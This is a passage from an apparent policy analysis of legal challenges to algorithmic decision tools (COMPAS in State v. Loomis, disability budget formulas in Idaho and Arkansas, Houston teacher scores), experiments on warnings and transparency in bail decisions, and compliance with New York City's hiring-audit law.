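These limits are hard to apply together. A judge who decides that someone cannot safely stay in the community is usually deciding to send them to prison, so a score that influences the first decision also influences the second. Horne had cited the scores when he ruled out probation, and the court upheld the sentence.

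Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. One of them, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, worried that her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She insisted that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. That distinction would be nearly impossible to enforce, because a judge who relied on a score can still write "considered" in the record.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted a more demanding rule that would make judges evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also admitted that the Supreme Court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Although the court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

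The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the warning would change little. The warning mentions that studies have raised questions, but it does not name them or explain how serious the problems are. A judge who heeds it therefore does not know how much to discount the score.

The comment also pointed to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have seen even when it is unreliable. A judge who would have put a defendant's risk at five out of ten might see a COMPAS score of nine, mark it down to seven because of the warning, and still end up two points higher than without the score. Researchers later tested this prediction about judges by experiment.

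### The US Supreme Court declines

Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. In March 2017 the justices asked for the federal government's opinion, which suggests at least some interest, but on 26 June they declined to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court, 2017).

The federal government's lawyers had advised the Supreme Court not to hear Loomis's appeal. They thought that risk scores raised new constitutional questions, including how far a score may reflect differences between men and women, but considered this the wrong test case, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017). Wisconsin had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes, and two courts had concluded that Loomis would have received the same sentence without it. The lawyers also argued that his sentence did not rest on undisclosed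 information. This is true only of the report, which Loomis saw, because the formula behind it was not disclosed.

When the Supreme Court refuses to hear a case, it doesn't decide who was right, so other states can still reach their own view. Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* that Iowa's Supreme Court left a sentence in place in 2018 after a challenge to a different tool, the Iowa Risk Revised.

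### What changed for defendants in Wisconsin

Loomis kept his sentence and never saw the formula. The ruling required later presentence reports that included a risk score to carry a warning to the judge. It also required judges to give reasons independent of the score, but this may have made sentences easier to defend on appeal. A defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper. After Loomis, a judge can answer that the sentence would have been the same anyway, and the other reasons are already on record.

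COMPAS remained in wide use. Six weeks after the ruling, Silvia Jackson, the corrections department's reentry director, wrote to a legislative committee that all three of the department's program divisions and more than 45 local county jurisdictions gave people the assessment at intake (Jackson, 2016, *Responses to Study Committee's Questions*). The ruling did not require them to stop, since Loomis had challenged only the use of COMPAS at sentencing. Jackson described COMPAS as validated "both internally and externally", although the court had just said that no study had been completed for Wisconsin.

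One of the warning's cautions may have been out of date from the start. An undated Wisconsin Department of Corrections document, released through a records request, describes how the department had "normed" COMPAS on a Wisconsin population. Norming sets what counts as a high score. For example, a raw total higher than 85% of a national sample would earn a nine out of ten. If offenders in Wisconsin tend to have higher totals, the same answers might earn only a seven when compared with theirs.

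Norming does not measure whether people who score nine go on to reoffend; that requires a validation study. So the warning could have been wrong about the national sample even if it was right that the study was missing. The court wanted the warning updated regularly but did not say who should update it, and a judge reading it cannot tell which parts are still true.

There is little evidence on whether judges pay attention to the warning. In an undergraduate thesis, Loudermilk Bhatia examined people who entered Wisconsin's adult prisons in 2019 and found that those with higher COMPAS levels did not, on average, stay longer. If anything, prisoners rated low risk stayed longer. Loudermilk Bhatia concluded that judges depart from the scores when sentencing.

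That conclusion goes too far. The analysis controlled for age, race, ethnicity and marital status but not for the crime. Someone with no record who commits a very serious assault may score low and serve ten years, while a persistent car thief may score high and serve two. Everyone in the data had gone to prison, so the analysis cannot show whether scores influenced who was sent there. The judges may not have seen these scores, because the data recorded each person's COMPAS level at admission and, according to Jackson's memo, prison staff assess new arrivals within eight weeks.

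Loudermilk Bhatia also interviewed a Wisconsin lawyer, who said the pandemic had brought in newer judges who relied heavily on risk tools. This is one lawyer's impression, but if it is accurate, the warning did little to limit those judges' reliance on the tools.

### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which is public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare uses a formula to set each person's annual budget. The formula cut some budgets by up to 42%, according to a complaint published by ACLU of Idaho (2019), the civil liberties group whose lawyers helped bring the case. The lead plaintiff, K.W., was a thirty-year-old man with an assessed functional age of fifteen months.

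The department called its reasons for the cuts trade secrets. James Piotrowski, another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told Courthouse News Service that before the lawsuit officials "literally refused to show the formula to anyone". The plaintiffs sued in 2012 and won an injunction that stopped the cuts while the case continued. The injunction also made the state open its formulas to all Idaho residents, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

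The department then asked the court to approve the notices it sent people about their budgets. The judge refused because the notices did not explain the reductions, which made the reductions very difficult to challenge, according to a later order in the case, *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. The judge eventually extended the injunction to everyone in the programme and everyone applying to it. The department appealed, arguing that a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property, but the federal appeals court upheld the extension, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* indicates how much money was at stake.

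Once the plaintiffs had the formula, their experts could test it, and they found statistical flaws. Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer in Idaho, said in a 2017 interview with the organisation that the state had thrown out about two thirds of its historical records as unreliable and built the formula from the rest. According to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill held in March 2016 that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered more safeguards. The two sides announced a settlement that October.

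Idaho is the clearest case here of forced disclosure reducing harm. But the order that stopped the cuts came years before the final ruling on the formula, and the court issued it because the department had failed to explain the cuts. The evidence of bad statistics came later. Publishing the formula also wouldn't have helped K.W. without lawyers and statisticians to analyze and challenge it.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

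Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help disabled people on Medicaid received at home. The state then gave the decision to an algorithm, a change that affected about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). The Arkansas Department of Human Services attributes the change to the federal government, which had approved a merged home-care programme called ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours.

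The algorithm sorted people into groups based on their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. It limited most people to fewer than 40 hours of care a week, according to Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They alleged that the switch to the algorithm had cut care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). That would reduce 40 hours of care a week to about 23.

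The dispute exposed an error in the software. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that it had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. But Judge Wendell Griffen barred the algorithm in May 2018 because the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, not because of the error. An agency can correct that failure by giving proper notice of the same formula.

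The protection also came late for most people. Griffen's first order covered only the seven plaintiffs, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in November 2017. The algorithm could therefore keep setting everyone else's hours until May 2018.

Within days of the May ruling, the department proposed an emergency rule so that it could keep using the algorithm without first notifying the public. Griffen blocked the rule and held the department in contempt, the Associated Press reported. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two because it considered the emergency rule compatible with Griffen's order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Arkansas also could not simply go back to relying on nurses' judgment, because a federal Medicaid official told the state that the government "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion",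 the Democrat-Gazette reported.

Arkansas moved to a different assessment tool in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the recipients' side, describes the new tool as technically simpler, but says it found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care. Some of them may really not have qualified, but people could now lose all their hours, where the old algorithm had reduced them.

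Many people also lost their care before they could appeal. KHOZ, a local broadcaster, reported on a woman named Elder who had received home help and delivered meals since 2015. The state assessed her in January 2019, told her on 15 March that it would remove her from the programme, and did so on 25 March, the day her appeal letter arrived. She and others had to go back to court to argue that federal rules required their benefits to continue during an appeal.

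The first lawsuit got rid of a faulty algorithm, and some of the people the suit had protected were probably worse off a year later. Blaming disclosure for that would be unfair, but the case shows that defeating one formula in court does little to constrain the formula that replaces it.

### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston case resembles Loomis most closely, because both centred on a company's trade secret. The Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly with a "value-added" score, which compares pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier tests. SAS Institute, a software company, calculated the scores and did not disclose its method even to the district. The district used the scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and the teachers' union sued in 2014.

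The union's expert got limited access to SAS's system during the lawsuit but could not reproduce the scores. In May 2017, a federal judge threw out several of the union's claims in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* but let the due process claim go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Even a teacher who found a mistake might not get it fixed, since each score depended partly on other teachers' results and the district did not want to recalculate them all.

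The district settled that October, although the teachers' argument was almost the same as the one Loomis had lost with a year earlier. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. The teachers never got the formula, and no trial established that anybody's score was wrong.

### Why Loomis lost

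Due process protects liberty and property, so Loomis and the plaintiffs in Idaho and Houston had to show that one of these was at stake. The Arkansas court decided its case on public notice instead. Care budgets in Idaho and teaching jobs in Houston counted as property. Loomis stood to lose six years of liberty, which surely deserves at least as much protection, so this requirement doesn't explain why he did worse.

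Access to the formula explains more of the difference in outcomes. Loomis's expert could testify that COMPAS was a poor fit for sentencing, but without the formula nobody could show that Loomis's own score was wrong. The Idaho experts, who had the formula, could point to specific flaws. Access was not essential, though, since Houston's teachers did well even though their expert could not check the scores.

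| Case | What the formula decided | Could an expert test it? | What stopped or limited its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | One reason among several for a sentence | No | Court-imposed limits and a warning |
| Idaho | A person's care budget | Yes, after a court order | An injunction against the cuts |
| Arkansas | A person's hours of care | Yes, at least in part | A ban until the state adopted it properly |
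| Houston | A rating that could lead to dismissal | Not fully | A settlement before trial |

The most important difference was probably how much depended on the formula alone. In Idaho and Arkansas, the formula was the only reason for the cut, whereas a judge in Wisconsin could set the score aside and still impose the same sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court therefore never had to decide how good COMPAS was. It also didn't have to decide whether COMPAS would count as sound scientific evidence at a trial, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

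It probably also mattered that the judges in Loomis were reviewing their own courts, while in the other three cases they reviewed an agency or a school district. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had set up a committee in 2004 to look for policies that would improve public safety and reduce imprisonment, and it took pride in leading the country on "evidence-based" practice. Banning the scores would have meant telling the state's judges that they had been sentencing people improperly.

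### Idaho's 2019 statute

A legislature can remove trade-secret protection without waiting for a lawsuit. Idaho did so in 2019 for pretrial risk assessment tools, which help judges decide whom to release before trial. Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code requires the builders of these tools to let the public inspect, audit and test the records and data used to build and validate them. Defendants may review all the calculations and data behind their own score, and nobody may cite trade secrecy to block a request for evidence in a criminal case.

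Such a law covers only decisions before trial. If it had applied to sentencing, it would have answered Loomis's complaint about secrecy. It is also hard to use, because someone in jail before a bail hearing may have only a few days to obtain the calculations and find a person who can interpret them, and public defenders rarely have access to a statistician. The law may do more good when a researcher or campaign group uses it to test a tool once for all defendants. It is unknown whether the law has spared anyone a wrongful detention.

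### The cases nobody brings

The Idaho, Arkansas and Houston cases make litigation look more effective than it is. The plaintiffs faced drastic cuts or feared for their jobs, and the ACLU, a legal aid organisation or a union backed them. People who lose an hour of care a week seldom find a lawyer and may never learn that a formula was responsible.

Suppose that 100 agencies of equal size use faulty formulas. Five cut people's care by 40% and the other 95 cut it by 3%. Lawyers sue the worst five and win four times, which looks like an 80% success rate. But the 95 smaller cuts, none of which appears in a law report, remove more care in total than the five large ones (95 × 3 = 285, against 5 × 40 = 200).

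The court record could also understate what lawsuits achieve. An agency that has read about the Idaho case may quietly fix its formula or decide not to buy one, and those decisions also leave no judgment to count.

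## Experiments: do warnings and explanations change decisions?

Court records cannot show what sentence a judge would have given without Wisconsin's written warning. An experiment can help estimate the warning's effect by giving the same cases to different people and showing the warning to only some of them.

### Wisconsin's warning, tested on people with jury experience

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) reports the most direct test. The researchers recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and asked them to make bail decisions using fifty past cases. They already knew which defendants had reoffended within two years, so they could check how good the decisions were. In the main version, participants decided each case before seeing the COMPAS prediction, then decided again after seeing it. Some saw the prediction alone, and others saw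 it with the Wisconsin court's cautions.

The warnings affected participants' confidence and their estimates of the chance of reoffending, but not their bail decisions, according to *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Max Planck Law's summary of the study. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

A warning can change someone's estimate of risk without changing their decision. Suppose someone refuses bail whenever the risk of reoffending seems higher than 50%. If a warning lowers their estimate for one defendant from 75% to 65%, they still refuse bail. In sentencing, a lower estimate might well matter because a judge can shorten a sentence by a few months. Wisconsin's warning applies to sentencing, but the experiment covered only bail, so the experiment may miss some of the warning's effect.

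The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warning into plain language and also told participants how inaccurate the predictions were, so the vagueness that the Harvard Law Review had complained about is probably not the main problem. The warning also did not affect bail decisions when participants saw the prediction from the start, or when the researchers used more cases of violent crime.

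The researchers then gave participants feedback on their answers and paid them for correct ones, which had a small and statistically weak effect. When the researchers also added strong graphic warnings, participants became less likely to follow the advice, but they rejected it more often when it was closer to the truth.

The graphic warnings produced distrust, but a warning is useful only if it helps people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. If 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions are right, someone who always follows them is right 70 times. If a warning persuades that person to reject one prediction in five at random, they keep 56 of the right answers and correct 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for a total of 62. They do better than 70 only if more than half of the predictions they reject are wrong, and a list of general cautions doesn't help them tell which predictions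 are wrong.

A warning that made people more lenient could spare some defendants a needless stay in jail, even if it led to more mistakes overall. But the court's own warning did not change bail decisions, so it did not have that benefit either.

### Showing people the formula

Loomis had asked for the formula itself, a much fuller disclosure than a list of cautions. The best evidence on whether seeing a formula helps the person using it comes from four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). A total of 3,800 people used a simple statistical model to estimate what New York apartments had sold for.

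In the first experiment, everyone saw the same apartments, described by the same eight facts. One group had no model, and everyone else also saw the same predicted prices from a model. Half of those with a model saw only the predictions, while the other half could also see how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers also varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight.

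People who could see the two-factor formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of an eight-factor model whose workings were hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to get wrong, such as an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, which makes little sense for a home that sleeps two people. Participants who saw the formula could have spotted the problem, but they corrected the prediction less than those who could not see it. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US median.

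The researchers' explanation is information overload. People busy reading the formula may not have noticed that the apartment was unusual. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants priced every apartment before they were introduced to the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the other, a red message told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage.

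That message appeared only beside unusual cases and identified what was unusual about them, whereas the Wisconsin court's cautions are the same for every defendant. A comparable warning for COMPAS might point out that a high score rests mostly on arrests from twenty years ago. Writing it would require knowing the formula, which Northpointe kept secret.

The visible formula did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the weights and seeing where the model would fail. In Idaho's disability case, the plaintiffs' experts likewise found the flaws once they had the formula. Someone looking for a model's weaknesses can use its formula in a way that someone hurrying through a list of cases may not.

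Participants who saw the model's inflated prices overestimated the strange apartments by more than people with no model. This fits the Harvard Law Review's prediction about anchoring, and the researchers suspected that the predicted price had acted as an anchor. But pricing apartments is very different from sentencing, and a different model might have given different results.

### How much a score sways judges

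A warning can only undo whatever influence the score has, so it matters how large that influence is. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab measured it with real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they randomly selected half of the county's first hearings after arrest. The court commissioner, who decides on bail, could see a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in those hearings but not in the others.

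The assessment uses nine factors, such as age and criminal record, to rate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested for a new crime. Local rules then turn the ratings into a recommendation about bail. The trial tested only whether having the assessment changed decisions. Unlike COMPAS, the assessment has a published formula, but the trial did not test the effect of publishing it, because no commissioner received a version with a secret formula.

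*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Showing the commissioner the score raised the share of decisions that matched the recommendation from about 70% to nearly 76%. It did not make the decisions more accurate, in the sense of reserving cash bail for people who would otherwise miss court or commit a crime.

The shift was larger for some defendants. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), looked at people who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime. Commissioners released 58% of them without cash bail when they could not see the score, and 45% when they could. An earlier analysis, summarised in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), found that decisions about women became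 more lenient when commissioners saw the score, while decisions about men barely changed.

Griffin and colleagues found no significant change in rearrests, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. They suspect that the score did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well in Dane County, and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimated that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

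These results give a rough upper limit on what a warning could have achieved there. In 1,000 hearings, the score led to about 56 more decisions that matched the recommendation. A warning that made commissioners ignore the score completely would have reversed those 56 decisions and left the average time in jail about the same.

The ceiling could be higher elsewhere, since COMPAS may carry more weight at a sentencing than this score did at a bail hearing. The trial may also understate the score's influence. A commissioner who sees the score in every other case might start to judge the remaining cases the way the score does, which would shrink the measured difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate several judges and measured how much their biases could change the estimated effect.

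### A larger effect in Utah

Some of the same researchers ran a bigger trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for 9,855 cases. Utah judges made the first decision about bail from a file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. For randomly selected defendants, they also had the Public Safety Assessment.

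| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge released the defendant without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

In both places, the score raised agreement with the recommendations by about six percentage points. Dane County's commissioners were already more lenient than the recommendations, and their changes in each direction cancelled out. Utah's judges were much harsher than the recommendations, so moving towards them led the judges to release about 53 more of every 1,000 defendants without cash bail.

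If a warning had persuaded Utah's judges to discount the score, they would probably have gone back towards cash bail. Distrust of an algorithm protects defendants only if judges would make better decisions without it, and Wisconsin's cautions seem to be based on the assumption that they would.

In the Utah figures, Imai and colleagues use "release" to mean the judge's decision, and some people counted as released stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold or an earlier case. The figures therefore show that judges demanded cash less often, but not how many fewer days people spent in jail as a result.

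*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research published mainly between 2010 and 2025 and concluded that risk scores had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often overrode the recommendations, and in Virginia the recommendations' influence on sentences faded over time. The review counted Dane County as the first field trial of its kind and does not cover the Utah results. Studies of judges have mostly not found the reliance that the law professor Danielle Citron warned of when Wisconsin's court approved COMPAS in 2016. She said people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a fault (EPIC, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks*, 2016).

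Judges' frequent overrides make the warning seem less necessary, but they don't prove good judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm by using relevant details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little. A warning to be sceptical of the score would presumably encourage both groups to override it.

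### Explanations and public trust

Governments also publish information about algorithms in the hope that people will trust them more. Grimmelikhuijsen's Dutch experiments, in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), separated two kinds of transparency. These were access, meaning that outsiders can inspect the algorithm, and explanation, meaning that the person gets an understandable reason for the decision. Participants read about either a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot.

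*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* found that an explanation made a decision seem more trustworthy, while access mattered much less. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* and again found that explanations raised trust, but this time access helped too. FORRT's online atlas of replications therefore lists the outcome as mixed. The finding about explanations looks fairly solid, but the one about access could depend on where researchers run the experiment.

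An explanation can raise trust without reducing harm. For example, a welfare office might suspect 100 people of fraud and be wrong about 40 of them. If it adds a clear explanation to each letter and all 100 trust the office more, the 40 innocent people are still under suspicion, and some may be less inclined to appeal because the decision sounds reasonable.

An explanation could also help people affected by a decision, if it contains something they can check. For example, a claimant who learns that low water use prompted an investigation can show the office that the meter is broken. But this depends on people using the explanation to contest the decision. Grimmelikhuijsen's experiments instead measured how trustworthy the decision seemed to readers who had nothing at stake.

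*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which any form of explanation raised trust. One of them, with 1,005 participants, tested specific instructions for getting the outcome they wanted. The researchers suggest that people may appreciate the government's effort to explain, whatever form the explanation takes. If so, an agency with a poor algorithm could gain as much trust from an explanation as an agency with a good one.

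People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the simple formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not follow it more closely. Judged by a trust survey alone, the visible formula would have seemed a small success, even though it did not improve estimates for ordinary apartments.

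### Would officials behave differently?

Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested Wisconsin's warning only on laypeople, who read short descriptions of cases. Judges have training and experience, hear from lawyers and have to defend their decisions in public. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) acknowledges that participants in many such studies only make predictions, while officials make decisions, but argues that the results can still reveal general patterns in how people use algorithms.

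Some of those patterns seem to carry over. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which professional judges were prone to anchoring, so legal training doesn't remove the problem the Harvard Law Review described. In an earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, laypeople changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. The measure differs from Dane County's, but both results suggest that people mostly stick with their own view.

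Other laboratory patterns may not carry over to real courts. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found that showing laypeople a risk score had different effects for Black and white defendants at the high end of the scale. The Dane County trial found no significant change in racial fairness. The laboratory finding is still relevant, because the review also describes evidence from Virginia that judges who departed from the algorithm's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

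It is unclear whether the experiment overstates or understates the effect of Wisconsin's warning. Participants were reading the cautions for the first time, in a paid task, whereas a judge sees the same five cautions in report after report and may soon stop reading them. But in court, unlike in the experiment, a defence lawyer can quote the warning, and a judge who has to answer that argument may think harder about the score. A null result from 878 people also cannot rule out a small effect, which could still matter across thousands of sentences.

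Newer research has begun to include professionals. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, studied trust among police and lawyers, but trust is again a poor guide to whether they use the advice well. Changing the order of work may do more than adding information. *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, a dissertation on AI advice, found that people over-relied on AI less often when the system interrupted them and made them think at the moment of decision. Similarly, in the third apartment experiment, seeing the formula did not harm people who had committed to their own estimates first. But deciding first does not make a weak warning effective. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants also did so, and the court's cautions still made no difference to their bail decisions.

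No published experiment appears to have tested Wisconsin's warning on sitting judges. The state could run one by giving judges different versions of the warning at random and comparing their sentences, much as Dane County did with the score. A planned experiment in Texas will test disclosure about the judges themselves. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions* describes a grant to study whether public accountability and feedback can reduce racial inequality in bail decisions, and says there is very little evidence on the question.

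## Compliance studies: New York City's hiring audit law

Participants in the experiments on warnings and formulas already had the information, but a job applicant in New York has to find it. Three research teams and the state's auditors have checked whether employers publish what Local Law 144 requires and whether the published figures are informative.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment about whom to hire or promote. Whether a tool is covered depends largely on the word "substantially". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to DLA Piper, the department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion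 reached some other way.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of hiring software. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language but gives a couple of other factors equal weight. The law doesn't cover that company. If its hiring managers in fact look mostly at the AI's output, it is hard to see how anyone would find out. Two employers can also buy the same product and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law covers it, so the same software might reject someone both at a company that has to publish an audit and at one that doesn't.

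*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) blames industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The researchers read all 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Seven came from software developers, six from employment law firms and thirteen from civil society groups, while labour unions had little presence. Some of the researchers had contributed to the civil society comments, so they were not neutral about the outcome.

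A bias audit under Local Law 144 must cover sex, race and combinations of the two, but need not cover age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023 a tutoring company settled a federal claim that its software had rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The law would not have required an audit to test for this kind of age discrimination.

The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, which greatly affects how much a company with thousands of applicants could owe. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation.

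Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. But under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, and federal regulators or private lawyers can act on it. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 may therefore be helping a potential plaintiff. *Null Compliance* suggests that some lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is safer than publishing.

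That advice could easily make financial sense. Suppose a company thinks that publishing a ratio of 0.7 adds a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $5 million, for an expected cost of $100,000. If the maximum fine for not publishing is $547,500, the city would have to catch and fully fine about 18% of silent companies for publishing to be cheaper. These odds are invented, but the city's actual enforcement rate is far below 18%.

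### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for an audit and a notice. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. They checked the students' findings and then emailed the employers to ask for corrections.

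The search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both, although an employer that uses a covered tool needs both.

An employer with no audit on its website may still be complying with the law, so the researchers were right not to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking it. The employer may not use a hiring algorithm, or may have decided that its algorithm is out of scope. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding an audit it already has. It may also send its notices by email, or have posted everything on a page that no student found. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, but an outside observer cannot tell which one applies.

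The researchers call this "null compliance". The public can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covers. If 20 of the 267 employers used covered tools, 14 audits would mean that 70% of those 20 had published one, but if 200 used them, the figure would be 7%.

Asking the employers didn't help much. Only 26 replied, and companies with something to hide were presumably less likely to answer. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits the students had missed. One company said that, to comply, it did not use such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere.

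The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and warehouses or restaurants might behave differently. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The study gives stronger evidence on whether job seekers could find the documents. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Employers had put the documents in page footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, often among privacy notices and diversity reports. Fewer than a third of the documents that students flagged as possible audits were audits. One employer published an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

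Professionals also struggled to find audit results. The *Cybersecurity Law Report*, a trade publication, ran its own searches and gathered tips from lawyers and auditors but found only five companies' results, according to Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*. *Null Compliance* had found 19 reports within a month of the law taking effect, including five that software vendors had posted.

### What auditors saw

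For *Auditing Work*, researchers invited 42 people to talk about the new system and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. According to *Null Compliance*, a companion study, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, and possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

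Selective publication might explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios collected for *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. For example, if 60 of 100 tools had ratios below 0.8, nine in ten of the employers with those results withheld them, and everyone else published, the public would see 46 audits, six of them bad. People would conclude that about 13% of tools have a problem, when the true figure is 60%.

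In one possible example, an employer removed its audit from the web before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions. It may have taken the audit down because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

More than one firm reported in interviews that employers withhold audits. This is decent evidence that some do, but it can't establish how common the practice is. Auditors also stand to gain customers from stricter enforcement.

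*Auditing Work* also found that auditors had great difficulty getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, mainly because the city has little power over software companies based in other states. But the vendor usually built the tool and may hold the data an auditor needs, so an employer may be unable to complete the required audit without the vendor's help.

### Inside 116 audits

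Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers, some of them from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits in total because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had audits they could find.

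In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the nine low ratios out of 386 in *Null Compliance*, which counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit may contain a dozen or more ratios, one for each sex, race and combination of the two, and a single low ratio places it in the 53%. The later study also covered many more audits.

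An unbiased tool can produce a low ratio by chance, especially when groups are small. If such a tool passes half of all applicants, and six racial groups have 50 applicants each, some groups will do a little better than others by luck. Because the law compares every group with the most successful one, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.7. With 5,000 applicants in each group, it would be about 0.96.

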